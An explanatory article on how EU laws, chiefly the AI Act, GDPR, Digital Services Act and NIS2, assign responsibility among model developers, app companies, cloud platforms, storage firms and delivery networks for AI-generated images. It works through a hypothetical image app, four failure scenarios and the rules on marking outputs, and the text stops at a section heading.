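# Who is responsible when AI outputs are stored and served by subcontracted infrastructure

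## The chain from model to stored output

A generative AI service produces output, which may be text, images, audio, video or code, in answer to a user's request. The company that offers the service under its name often has not trained its own model, and it rarely owns the computers that run the model or the disks that store the output. It rents these from other companies, some of which rent from others. By the time an output leaks or is found to be unlawful, several companies have handled it, but the person harmed usually knows the name of only one.

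Six EU laws each assign responsibility for part of this chain, and private contracts govern much of the rest. A company's duties depend largely on whether it trained the model, ran it, chose where to store the output, or only held the files.

### One image, five companies

For example, a small company in the EU (the app company) sells an image app under its own brand. Users type a description of the image they want (the prompt) and may add a photograph to alter. Another company, the developer, trained the image model. The app company reaches that model through a managed model platform, a cloud service that runs many developers' models and sells access to them. It stores the finished images with a second cloud firm, the storage firm. A content delivery network sends out the images from servers in many cities, which hold copies close to the people who open them. The platform, the storage firm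 and the delivery network are infrastructure contractors, which the app company pays to run, store or deliver part of its service.

When a user types a prompt for an image, the app company's software adds settings such as the image size, attaches a secret key that identifies the company as a paying customer, and sends the request to the platform. The platform checks the key, runs the prompt through a copy of the developer's model on its own machines, and returns the image. The developer plays no part at this point because it finished its work when it trained the model and handed it over. The app company then saves the image and the prompt in a bucket, a container for files at the storage firm, and records in its own database which user made which file. It gives the user a public link that anyone can open without logging in. The first time someone opens the link, the delivery network fetches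 the image from the bucket and keeps a copy, which it serves to later visitors.

The usual arrangements push the app company towards storing the picture, though it could in principle show it once and keep nothing. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, warns customers in its *FLUX API Integration Guide* that the links to its generated images stop working after ten minutes and are not meant for end users. It advises them to download each image at once and serve it from their own infrastructure, and suggests using cloud storage or a delivery network. This advice is for customers who buy directly from the developer rather than through a platform. With or without a platform, the app company makes the lasting copy and chooses the storage firm that holds it.

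### Wrappers, white labels and platforms

Programmers would call this app an API wrapper because it passes its users' requests to another company's model through an API and returns the answers. An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. In a white-label service, which users can hardly tell from a wrapper, one company builds the whole service and another sells it under its own brand, sometimes adding little more than a logo and a price. This adds a sixth company to the chain. The maker of a wrapper picks the bucket and its settings, but the seller of a white-label service may never have seen the bucket.

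Managed platforms also change who has a contract with whom. A business that buys a model through a cloud firm has a contract with the cloud firm and may have none with the developer, according to *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank. Schnurr's subject is high-risk AI, such as medical systems, but an image app buys its model in the same way. Some developers keep a legal link to the customer through a licence. For models that Microsoft sells this way from its catalogue, it runs the hosting and the access point, while the model's licence terms govern the customer's use of the model and the developer's accountability for its outputs. In the example, the app company accepts the developer's licence terms when it switches the model on and deals with the platform about everything else.

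A platform's brand doesn't reliably show whose machines run a model. Microsoft itself hosts the models it classes as Azure Direct Models, and developers such as OpenAI receive neither the prompts nor the outputs. But an answer on the Microsoft Learn question forum, citing Microsoft's documentation, reported that Anthropic's Claude models, sold through the same platform, ran on infrastructure that Anthropic managed. A forum answer is weak evidence and the arrangement may have changed since, but it gives buyers enough reason to check each model. The platform in the example runs the model itself and shares nothing with the developer.

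### Where the copies remain

By the time the user has a link, the prompt and the image exist in more places than the app shows. The app company directly controls two of them, its database and its bucket, and may have forgotten about the others.

Abuse-monitoring logs are records of requests that a platform or developer keeps to catch customers who break its rules. For customers who buy from it directly, OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, and they may contain prompts and responses. Its image endpoints store no other copy. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but if a scan flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI still keeps that image for manual review.

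Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets data retention separately for each model on its managed platform, Amazon Bedrock. Most of the models require no human review. For three of Anthropic's text models, however, AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, because Anthropic requires this as a condition of access, according to AWS's *Data retention*. A customer that has set its account to keep nothing cannot call those models. The rule does not apply to an image app, but it shows that a developer can decide what happens to data on machines it does not run. AWS once required customers of certain models to let it share their data with the developer, but it now calls that setting a legacy one and shares no customer content with developers. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may store and review any input or output image that looks like child sexual abuse material,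 and may report it.

The delivery network keeps a temporary copy of the file, called a cache, so that it doesn't have to fetch the file from the bucket for every request. On Fastly, one such network, each cached file can have a lifetime during which servers can deliver it without checking whether the original still exists. A customer can end this period early by purging the file. Fastly then stops serving the copy, though it may still exist on disk.

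Deleted outputs last longest in backups. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* describes a feature that keeps a deleted file restorable for a set period, seven days by default. After any recovery period ends, Google Cloud clears the data from its active systems and then from its backups. According to an older Google Cloud white paper, the first stage was complete about two months after the request, and Google kept backup snapshots for up to 180 days. On those figures, a picture removed from the app in January could remain in a backup into the summer.

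### Four failures

The app goes on sale in January 2027. Over the following months four things go wrong, each independent of the others.

- Failure A: a user uploads an ordinary photograph of a woman he knows and asks for a sexualised version. The app returns a realistic one. She never consented. He shares the public link, and the delivery network serves the image to everyone who opens it.
- Failure B: an employee of the app company changes the bucket's access settings by mistake. Strangers can now list and download everything in it without a password, and someone copies the prompts and the images.
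- Failure C: each image leaves the platform with an AI mark, a piece of signed data inside the file recording that a machine made it. The app company has switched on the delivery network's image compression to make pages load faster. The compressed copies that visitors receive no longer carry the mark.
- Failure D: a man who has never used the app finds himself in a harmless picture that a user made from a holiday photograph. He writes to the app company and asks it to delete the picture.

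Failure B exposes more than the public links the images were already on, each of which shows one picture to anyone who has the address. An open bucket exposes the whole collection, including pictures that users never shared and the prompts they typed to make them.

PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026) reports a large leak of this kind. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found that a Google Cloud bucket belonging to an Android app with more than 500,000 downloads needed no login. It held about 8.27 million files, including some 2.87 million AI-generated images and more than 1.5 million pictures that users had uploaded. The bucket appeared to contain every file since the app's launch in 2023, so it seems nobody was deleting old ones. The developers closed it soon after Cybernews contacted them. *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images*,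 a blog post by ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, describes a case that combines failures A and B, because the exposed pictures included deepfakes and "nudify" face swaps.

Failure C can happen without a mistake that anyone would notice. Cloudflare, a large delivery network, can resize and compress its customers' images on the way to the viewer. According to Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials*, this discards any Content Credentials (a common standard for signed data about an image's origin) unless the customer has turned on a setting to preserve them. Removing them doesn't change how the image looks.

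### The laws and their dates

The AI Act regulates AI systems and models according to their risk. It puts most duties on the provider, which markets a system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses one professionally. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing some duties and banning certain systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The Digital Services Act covers companies that carry or store other people's content. It exempts a hosting service from liability for illegal material it does not know about, if the service acts promptly once it finds out.

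The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, which include recognisable pictures of people and many prompts. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, from the processor, which works on the controller's behalf. The GDPR may change, because the European Parliament's press release on the July amendments, *AI Act*, mentions a separate proposal on data protection law that Parliament was still working on.

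The NIS2 Directive requires companies in listed sectors, including cloud providers and content delivery networks, to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for makers of connected devices and software. The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products, including software, without proving fault.

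The AI Act dates below come from the July amendment and from the consolidated article in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Cyber Resilience Act dates come from Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024).

| Law | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 |
| NIS2 Directive | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
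| AI Act: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act: most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: marking of outputs, for generators on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act: ban on sexual deepfake and child abuse tools | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for the main duties |
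| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Nearly everything in the table will therefore be in force when an app launches in January 2027. The main exceptions are most of the Cyber Resilience Act and the high-risk rules, which would rarely apply to an image app.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

AWS tells Bedrock customers that they are "responsible" for what they and their users enter and for the output. Cloud documentation often makes such statements, which are hard to apply because "responsible" has at least four meanings.

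A company may owe a duty to a regulator, in which case a public authority can order it to act, or fine it, even if nobody has been harmed. Failure C might never harm anyone, yet an authority could still ask who should have kept the mark in place.

Whether anyone owes a victim compensation is a separate question. The woman in failure A wants money, or at least a court order, and a fine would give her neither. Fines that the European Commission's AI Office imposes under the amended AI Act go into the EU's general budget. The amendment preserves individuals' remedies under national laws that protect their image, privacy and dignity, so she would probably bring her claim under those laws.

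Responsibility for securing data covers the daily work of setting passwords, patching servers and watching for intruders. Cloud firms usually divide this work under a "shared-responsibility model", in which the firm secures its infrastructure and the customer secures what it configures and stores there. In failure B the storage firm's own systems worked as designed.

The remaining meaning of "responsible" is bearing the cost under a contract. One company may promise to cover another's losses from a stated kind of claim, which is called an indemnity. This promise binds only the companies that made it, and the woman in failure A is not one of them. The platform could recover all its losses from the app company and still have to answer to an authority in its own name.

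### One company, several roles

Each law defines its own roles, so a company's role under one does not determine its role under another. The storage firm is a hosting service under the Digital Services Act, generally a processor under the GDPR, and a cloud provider with its own security duties under NIS2. It may have no role under the AI Act. The app company, which puts its name on the product, is likely to be a provider under the AI Act and a controller under the GDPR. Whether it is also a hosting service for the images in its storage bucket depends on the disputed question of whether an image made by a model counts as information from the user.

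A company's role can even differ between copies of the same file. The platform processes a prompt on the app company's behalf while the model runs, but if it then keeps the prompt in an abuse log for its own purposes, it may be the controller of that copy. The laws also apply side by side. The amended AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR untouched, so the picture in failure A can bring the app company before both an AI regulator and a data protection authority.

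## Provider, deployer and supplier under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company's role depends on what it did with an AI system or an AI model. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, according to the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help service for the Act. In the image app, the developer made a model and the app company built a system around it, so their duties differ. The contractors that run the model and store and deliver the images may have no duties under the Act.

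### The roles in Article 3

Article 3 of the Act defines who counts as what. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, an unofficial copy of the 2024 text, gives the definitions for AI systems:

- A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether it charges money.
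- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.
- An importer is a person or company in the EU that places on the market a system bearing the name or trademark of someone established outside the EU.
- A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available on the EU market.

To "make available" means to supply something for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. To "place on the market" means to do this for the first time.

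For general-purpose AI models, the Act regulates only the provider, which develops the model or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name. According to the Service Desk, an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on sale in the EU is not the model's provider and does not have to check whether the model complies with the Act.

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission acknowledges that image generators usually have a narrower range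 of abilities than language models, but includes them because they can produce such varied pictures. A model that can only sharpen images or fill in damaged areas does not qualify, however much computing went into it. The developer's model in the example draws whatever the user describes, so it very likely qualifies if its training exceeded the threshold.

### Placing the companies in the example

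| Who | Likely role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| App company | Provider of an AI system |
| Seller of a white-label version | Provider if it commissioned the app; otherwise unclear |
| Managed model platform | None for other companies' models |
| Storage firm and delivery network | None |
| Private user | None |

The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. It remains the provider when it sells through a platform, since the Commission counts offering a model through a cloud service as placing it on the market. A developer outside the EU has the same duties and must usually also appoint a representative in the EU. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that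 the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. None of these duties requires the developer to check a particular customer's pictures.

The app company is the only candidate for the system's provider, though this is less obvious because it only wrote a screen, chose some settings and added a name. A model plus an interface is a system, and nobody else in the chain put the two together. In its guidelines, the Commission says slightly more cautiously that a company that integrates someone else's model into a system and sells it "may be" the provider of that system. Still, it is hard to see who else could be the provider of an API wrapper that the company sells to the public under its own brand. The provider's duties include marking outputs as AI-generated.

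A white-label seller puts its own name on an app that someone else built. If it commissioned the app, it had the system developed and is the provider. If it bought a finished product that the builder also sells to others, it neither developed the system nor had it developed, which would leave the builder as provider and the seller as a distributor. But the seller is arguably still the provider, because users see only its name and the definition of provider gives weight to the name. For high-risk systems, the Act expressly makes whoever rebrands the system a provider. This special rule suggests that rebranding alone isn't enough for other systems, though a court could also read it as a clarification. A careful seller of a white-label image app would assume that it is a provider.

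Users can be deployers too. A newspaper that illustrates its articles with the app is a deployer, and so is the app company when its staff make advertisements with it. The man in failure A, who made a sexualised picture of a woman he knew, was acting privately, so he has no role under the Act. Any case against him would have to be brought under other law.

### Does the platform supply the model or only run it?

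The managed model platform sells access to the developer's model. This looks like "making available", which means supplying a model for use in the course of a commercial activity. But the customer receives only pictures, not the model, so one could equally describe the platform as a computer rental firm with the software already installed.

It is unclear from the Commission's examples which of these descriptions applies. In the closest example, a company that develops a model and uploads it to an online repository hosted by another company is the provider. But the platform runs the model and sells the results, whereas a repository only stores the file for others to download.

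Whether a platform makes another company's model available on the market usually makes little difference to its duties under the Act. A platform that sells the model under the other company's name is not its provider, because it neither developed the model nor had it developed. The Act has no distributor role for models, so the platform takes on no duty by making one available. A platform becomes a provider if it sells its own model or puts a finished assistant on the market under its own brand. If it resells another company's finished system, it is a distributor of that system.

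The storage firm and the delivery network neither develop the image app nor use it under their own authority, so they are not its providers or deployers. A storage bucket is also not an AI system under the Act's definition, because it returns the same file that someone put into it rather than inferring from its input how to generate outputs. The Act could apply to the two companies only as suppliers to a high-risk system.

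Supervision also depends on the split between model and system. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), which summarises the July amendments, explains that the Commission's AI Office also has exclusive power over a system when one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its underlying model. In the example the developer and the app company are unrelated, so the app company will normally deal with a national authority and the developer with the Commission. If the developer launched an identical app, the AI Office would supervise both the app and the model.

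### When changing a model makes a company its provider

App companies often adjust the models they use. For example, a firm can fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on a few thousand examples so that every picture matches its house style. Schnurr notes in a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe that a customer who fine-tunes a model on a cloud platform may become the provider of the new version, but the Commission's guidelines make this unlikely.

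Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁴. A fine-tuning job of 10²⁰ operations would be 20,000 times too small.

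Customers often don't know how much computing the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of its general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. The Commission justifies a relative test in its guidelines by arguing that adjusting a large model takes proportionately more computing than adjusting a small one, so a fixed number would treat the two differently.

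A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model takes on documentation, copyright and training-data duties for its modification only. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and comply with all the systemic-risk rules. The Commission expects that few modifications at present will make a company a provider.

It can also be unclear who modified the model. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the platform or the developer runs the training on its own machines, and the customer may never hold the resulting weights, the numbers that make up the model. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whose modification it is. The question hardly matters for the image app because so little computing is involved.

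### When the developer has excluded the EU

There is another way a small company could become the provider of a model it did not train. Suppose a developer supplies its model only outside the EU, and a customer builds the model into an app and sells the app in the EU. The Commission regards the model as entering the EU market with the app. The developer is still the model's provider unless it has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including building the model into systems meant for sale there. If it has, the customer becomes the provider of the model as well as the app.

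This closes a loophole, but the app company probably cannot fulfil the duties it takes on, because it would have to summarise training data it has never seen and document a training process it did not run. In practice, the rule works as a warning to app companies to read the licence before launch.

The guidelines do not cover a platform between the two companies. If a platform mistakenly offered an excluded model to EU customers, responsibility under the rule as written would still fall on the app company that built the model into its product.

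The guidelines are not binding. The Commission will rely on them when it enforces the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and each case depends on its facts.

### High-risk systems, which most image apps are not

Article 25, headed "Responsibilities along the AI value chain", applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, one of certain regulated products and that product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers specific uses in eight areas, such as employment and education. An app that makes pictures for the public fits neither description. The Service Desk puts deepfakes and chatbots in a separate class that mainly carries transparency duties. Article 25 therefore creates no duties for the five companies in the example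 unless somebody puts the system to a different use.

Even for high-risk systems, the article does not apply until 2 December 2027 (uses in Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (AI in regulated products). The Commission had proposed tying the dates to the readiness of technical standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. According to a European Parliament timeline updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

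If a company lawfully sold at least one unit of a system's type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

### How the provider's role moves

Suppose the app company also sells a general assistant that reads documents its users upload. A recruitment agency buys access and uses it to rank job applicants. The agency began as a deployer, but ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so after December 2027 the agency would be the provider of a high-risk system.

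Under Article 25(1), as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* (consolidated text of July 2026), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, if it substantially modifies such a system and the system remains high-risk, or if it changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The agency did the last of these. Companies can allocate the duties differently by contract when one of them rebrands a system, but the article contains no such option for modifications or changes of purpose.

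In its new role, the agency has to show before using the tool that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight. The agency also has to register the tool in an EU database, keep documentation for ten years and keep the logs the tool generates.

The app company stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", though it remains the provider of the assistant it sells to everyone else. Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with the agency. The July amendment specifies that this includes, where relevant, giving the agency enough technical documentation to assess compliance, telling it about known limitations and ways the system fails, and providing targeted technical access, for example to run tests. This duty falls on whoever first marketed the system, so the developer and the platform, which supplied parts of it, have no duty to the agency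 under Article 25(2).

The app company can avoid the duty to cooperate by stating clearly that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. Read literally, this opt-out makes all of Article 25(2) inapplicable, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role, so a company that forbade high-risk use could remain a provider alongside the agency. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted to penalise the more cautious company, and the rest of the opt-out sentence mentions only the duty to cooperate. The opt-out also makes sense only for a change of purpose, because a system that somebody rebrands or modifies under the other two rules is already high-risk.

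A line in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover providers who sell a general tool for almost any task. If their materials don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A clause forbidding these uses does not exclude them if the company's examples or advertising promote them. If the app company's website showed a recruiter sorting applications, the assistant would have been high-risk from the day it went on sale, with the app company as its provider, and the agency might be only a deployer. The guidelines are still a draft, and the consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft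 AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026).

Under Article 25(3), a manufacturer that sells a product together with a high-risk AI safety component under its own name is the provider of that component. The rule covers products under the laws listed in Section A of Annex I. The July amendment moved machinery out of that section, so makers of machines will get their requirements through the EU's machinery regulation instead. Article 25(5) preserves trade secrets and intellectual property, but it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. Recital 88, in the Act's explanatory preamble, provides similar protection for suppliers under paragraph 4.

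### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the only provision that could affect a company with no role in Article 3. It applies to the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated" in it. They must agree in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the supplier will give, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, so that the provider can comply fully with the Act. AI models are a new addition to the list and do not appear in the older wording, which myctrl.tools' *Article 25.4* reproduces.

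The Act requires no written agreement with anyone who offers tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, so the maker of a free programming library doesn't have to sign one with every hospital supplier that uses it. This exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. Under Article 53, the developer of an open general-purpose model without systemic risk has no duty to document it for the companies that build on it. But if one of those companies makes a high-risk system, Article 25(4) requires the two to have a written agreement on information and assistance, even if the company downloaded the model from a public repository and has never been in contact with the developer.

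Many models with public weights don't qualify as open-source. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only non-commercial use, and those that require a separate licence once a product exceeds a set number of users. Free access doesn't make a service open-source either. Schnurr gives the example of an AI agent that calls an online search service, which may be free but rarely comes with an open-source licence. The service's owner may not know that the agent exists. Schnurr doubts that the two sides could conclude a written agreement, and leaves open whether the duty to have one should apply to such services.

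### Is cloud storage a service "used or integrated" in the system?

Read literally, Article 25(4) could cover cloud storage. It applies to "services" without requiring them to have anything to do with AI, and "used" is broader than "integrated". The recruitment agency's tool probably stores its files with a cloud provider, and the agency could naturally say that the tool uses that service.

The provision requires a supplier to give only the help that the provider needs to meet its obligations, so the need for a written agreement should depend on what the storage holds. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and their providers must keep those logs as far as they control them. If a storage firm holds the logs, the agency needs assurance that it can retrieve them and that the firm will not delete them early. A fault in a store of company documents that the system consults before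 it answers would change the answers. Both kinds of storage are therefore good candidates for a written agreement. A bucket that only receives finished output is a weaker candidate, because the system would behave the same way without it.

Recital 88 supports the narrower reading because it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". Schnurr suggests that the more an input influences the system's risks, the more a provider can ask of its supplier. Under this approach, a storage firm would owe little beyond access to logs and security information, and its standard contract may already offer both.

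The image app in the example is not high-risk, so the storage firm falls outside Article 25(4), whichever suppliers that article covers. Nobody has to sign an agreement under it, and the Act has no equivalent requirement for ordinary apps. In failure B, where strangers copied the contents of the bucket, the storage firm's duties come from other laws.

### Direct agreements or a chain of them

Schnurr is mainly concerned with how information is supposed to reach the provider at the end of a long chain. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company buys its model through a cloud platform, as the image app does, but for a high-risk product. It may also fine-tune the model with data from a specialist firm and connect it to internal and external sources used in answering. Some of these inputs stay the same for years, and others change daily. The company may have no contract with the data firm or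 the developer.

Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers, which suggests that the provider deals with each supplier separately. Schnurr thinks this is unworkable. The provider can't sign an agreement with a company it has never heard of, and a supplier far upstream may not know where its product ended up.

In the sequential alternative, the provider makes agreements with the companies it deals with directly, and each of those obtains what it needs from its own suppliers. In the recruitment example, the agency would ask the app company, which would ask the platform, which would ask the developer. Schnurr prefers this approach because it follows existing contracts and uses what each company knows about its own suppliers. The word "incorporated" in Recital 88 gives the approach some textual support.

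The paper then proposes limiting the duties under Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, Schnurr argues, rules for a small class of dangerous systems would spread to the whole market for digital services, and suppliers might stop selling to makers of medical AI. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier that marketed its product for such uses, or that knew of the use under an existing contract and accepted it. A covered supplier could not contract out of the duty, but it could refuse requests unrelated to a specific obligation under the Act.

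This proposal runs into difficulty one step further up the supply chain. If the developer has no direct contract with the agency, it owes the agency no duty under Article 25(4). It owes none to the platform either, because the platform is not the provider of a high-risk system. The platform can pass on only what its contract with the developer entitles it to. Schnurr admits that Article 25(4) largely does not address these upstream flows and asks for official guidance on them.

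The gap is smaller for general-purpose models, because Article 53 separately requires most of their developers to supply documentation to companies that build systems on them. Data firms and developers of narrower models have no such duty. Even for general-purpose models, the documentation is general and will not explain why a particular tool failed. The gap would matter most after an accident, because providers must report and investigate serious incidents, but the Act's article on incidents does not require suppliers to help them. Article 25(4) is therefore the only basis in the Act for requiring a supplier's help.

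Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which the paper appeared but bear no responsibility for its contents. The practical objections to bilateral agreements are sound, whoever funded them. However, Microsoft sells access to other companies' models, and the direct-contract limit would spare many firms in that business. A better rule would keep the chain but require each supplier to pass requests upstream. Schnurr's version relies on each company's commercial contracts for this.

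### Guidance that has not arrived

The Commission could resolve much of this by publishing its view. In December 2025 it announced that it would issue guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain in 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). According to a footnote in the draft high-risk guidelines of May 2026, the value-chain guidelines were still in preparation and would explain the three situations in Article 25(1) in more detail. The Commission appears not to have published them by early December 2026.

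Voluntary model contract terms for high-risk providers and their suppliers do not seem to exist yet. Under Article 25(4), the AI Office "may" develop them, free of charge and in an easily usable electronic format. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 90* uses "could", so neither text requires the AI Office to act. The closest document is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), written for public bodies that buy AI systems. It is a working document that the Commission says does not reflect its official position. It covers the purchase of a finished system, so a company negotiating with its cloud firm over access to logs would have to write most of the terms itself.

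## Marking outputs and the ban on sexual deepfake tools

The AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover the image app, but two other parts of the Act will apply from the day it goes on sale. Article 50 requires companies to make artificial content recognisable. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5, which lists prohibited practices, has banned certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Both articles regulate AI systems and their use, so they generally do not apply to a company that supplies only a model, disk space or a network.

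### Marks for machines, labels for people

Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must make sure that software can recognise the output as artificial. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the provider must both put a machine-readable mark on the output and give people who come across the output a way to check for that mark.

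Source code, very short texts such as captions, and standard edits that don't change the meaning of the original need no mark. For example, removing red eyes from a portrait requires no mark, but replacing the face does. The mark should record that a machine made the picture, not who typed the prompt, because the Commission says providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose.

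Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles an existing person, object, place or event and that people would wrongly take for genuine. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so a realistic picture of a person who could plausibly exist may count. People must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools. A newspaper that illustrates a story with a deepfake from the app therefore has to add a label, because the hidden mark in the file isn't enough. The Commission expects the newspaper to take proportionate steps, such as terms in its contracts with distributors, to keep the label visible when readers first see the picture. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a more discreet disclosure is enough.

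Private users have no labelling duty, even if they post their deepfakes on social media, but someone who regularly earns money from deepfakes is acting professionally and must label them.

### What compression does to a mark

A provider can mark a picture in several ways. Metadata, like the signed data in failure C, is a record stored in the file alongside the picture. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels that software can detect but people can't see. A fingerprint is a short code that the provider calculates from the picture and keeps in a database. To check a picture, software calculates its code and looks for a match in the database.

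Storing a file doesn't change it, so its metadata and watermarks survive, as they do on a delivery network that passes on exact copies. They are at risk when a company compresses, resizes or converts a picture, because the software reads the pixels and writes a new file, often without the metadata. Copying the metadata across doesn't fully solve the problem, because in a standard such as Content Credentials the signature is tied to the original picture data and no longer matches the altered picture. The delivery network has to record its own change and sign the new file.

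| Mark | Where it is | After compression, resizing or conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the file, beside the picture | Usually lost, unless the software preserves it and signs again |
| Watermark | In the pixels | Usually survives moderate changes, but not always heavy compression or cropping |
| Fingerprint | In a database outside the file | Can still match after moderate changes if the provider designed it to tolerate them |

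The fingerprint row covers two kinds of fingerprint. An exact fingerprint changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it can't identify a compressed copy. A perceptual fingerprint describes roughly what the picture looks like, so it tolerates small changes but sometimes matches the wrong picture. Both kinds work only as long as somebody maintains the database.

Article 50 requires the provider's technical solution to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. The Commission explains that a robust solution still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks. It calls metadata "less robust" and accepts it as the only mark in narrowly defined cases, such as a car's navigation system whose outputs can't leave the car. This exception doesn't cover a public image app, whose outputs can leave the app.

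### Who marks when the model is behind an API

An app company has the duty to mark outputs even if it reaches its model through an API. Article 50 applies to AI systems and not expressly to general-purpose models. The European Commission encourages developers to build marks into their models, because this helps the companies that build on them, but doesn't require it.

The app company may use a mark that the developer or a specialist firm has added if the mark meets the legal standard, but the company must be able to show that the mark meets it. If the company depends on someone else's detection tool, it must also make sure that the tool complies.

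A company can mark outputs inside the model, while the model is running, or afterwards in the software around it. A developer that marks pictures in its own app may do so at the last stage, in which case customers who buy the bare model through a platform get unmarked pictures. Testing before launch can show whether this happens.

Open-source licences make little difference to the app company. Someone who publishes an open model or a free component that isn't itself an AI system has no duty under Article 50, but the article still applies to AI systems released under an open-source licence. If the app company downloads an open model that adds no marks and runs it on rented servers, the company has to mark the outputs itself.

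The Commission also gives the example of a company that modifies someone else's generator and puts it into service under its own name. That company becomes the provider of the modified system, while the original provider remains responsible for the original. The example leaves open whether a white-label seller that changes only the logo also becomes a provider.

### The code of practice

The Commission published a voluntary code on marking and labelling in June 2026 and has since approved it. Signatories agree to combine digitally signed metadata with further marking, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). A careful company would do roughly the same anyway, based on the guidelines' remarks on metadata.

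Signing the code mainly simplifies supervision. Authorities will concentrate on whether a signatory has kept to the code, and may treat compliance with it as a reason to reduce a fine. A company that hasn't signed should explain how its own measures compare with the code, and can expect more requests for information. But signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that Google has signed.

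Only providers and deployers with duties under Article 50 can sign the code, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. A firm therefore can't sign as a storage provider or delivery network, but a cloud firm that also sells its own image generator can sign as the generator's provider.

### Failure C: the compressed copies

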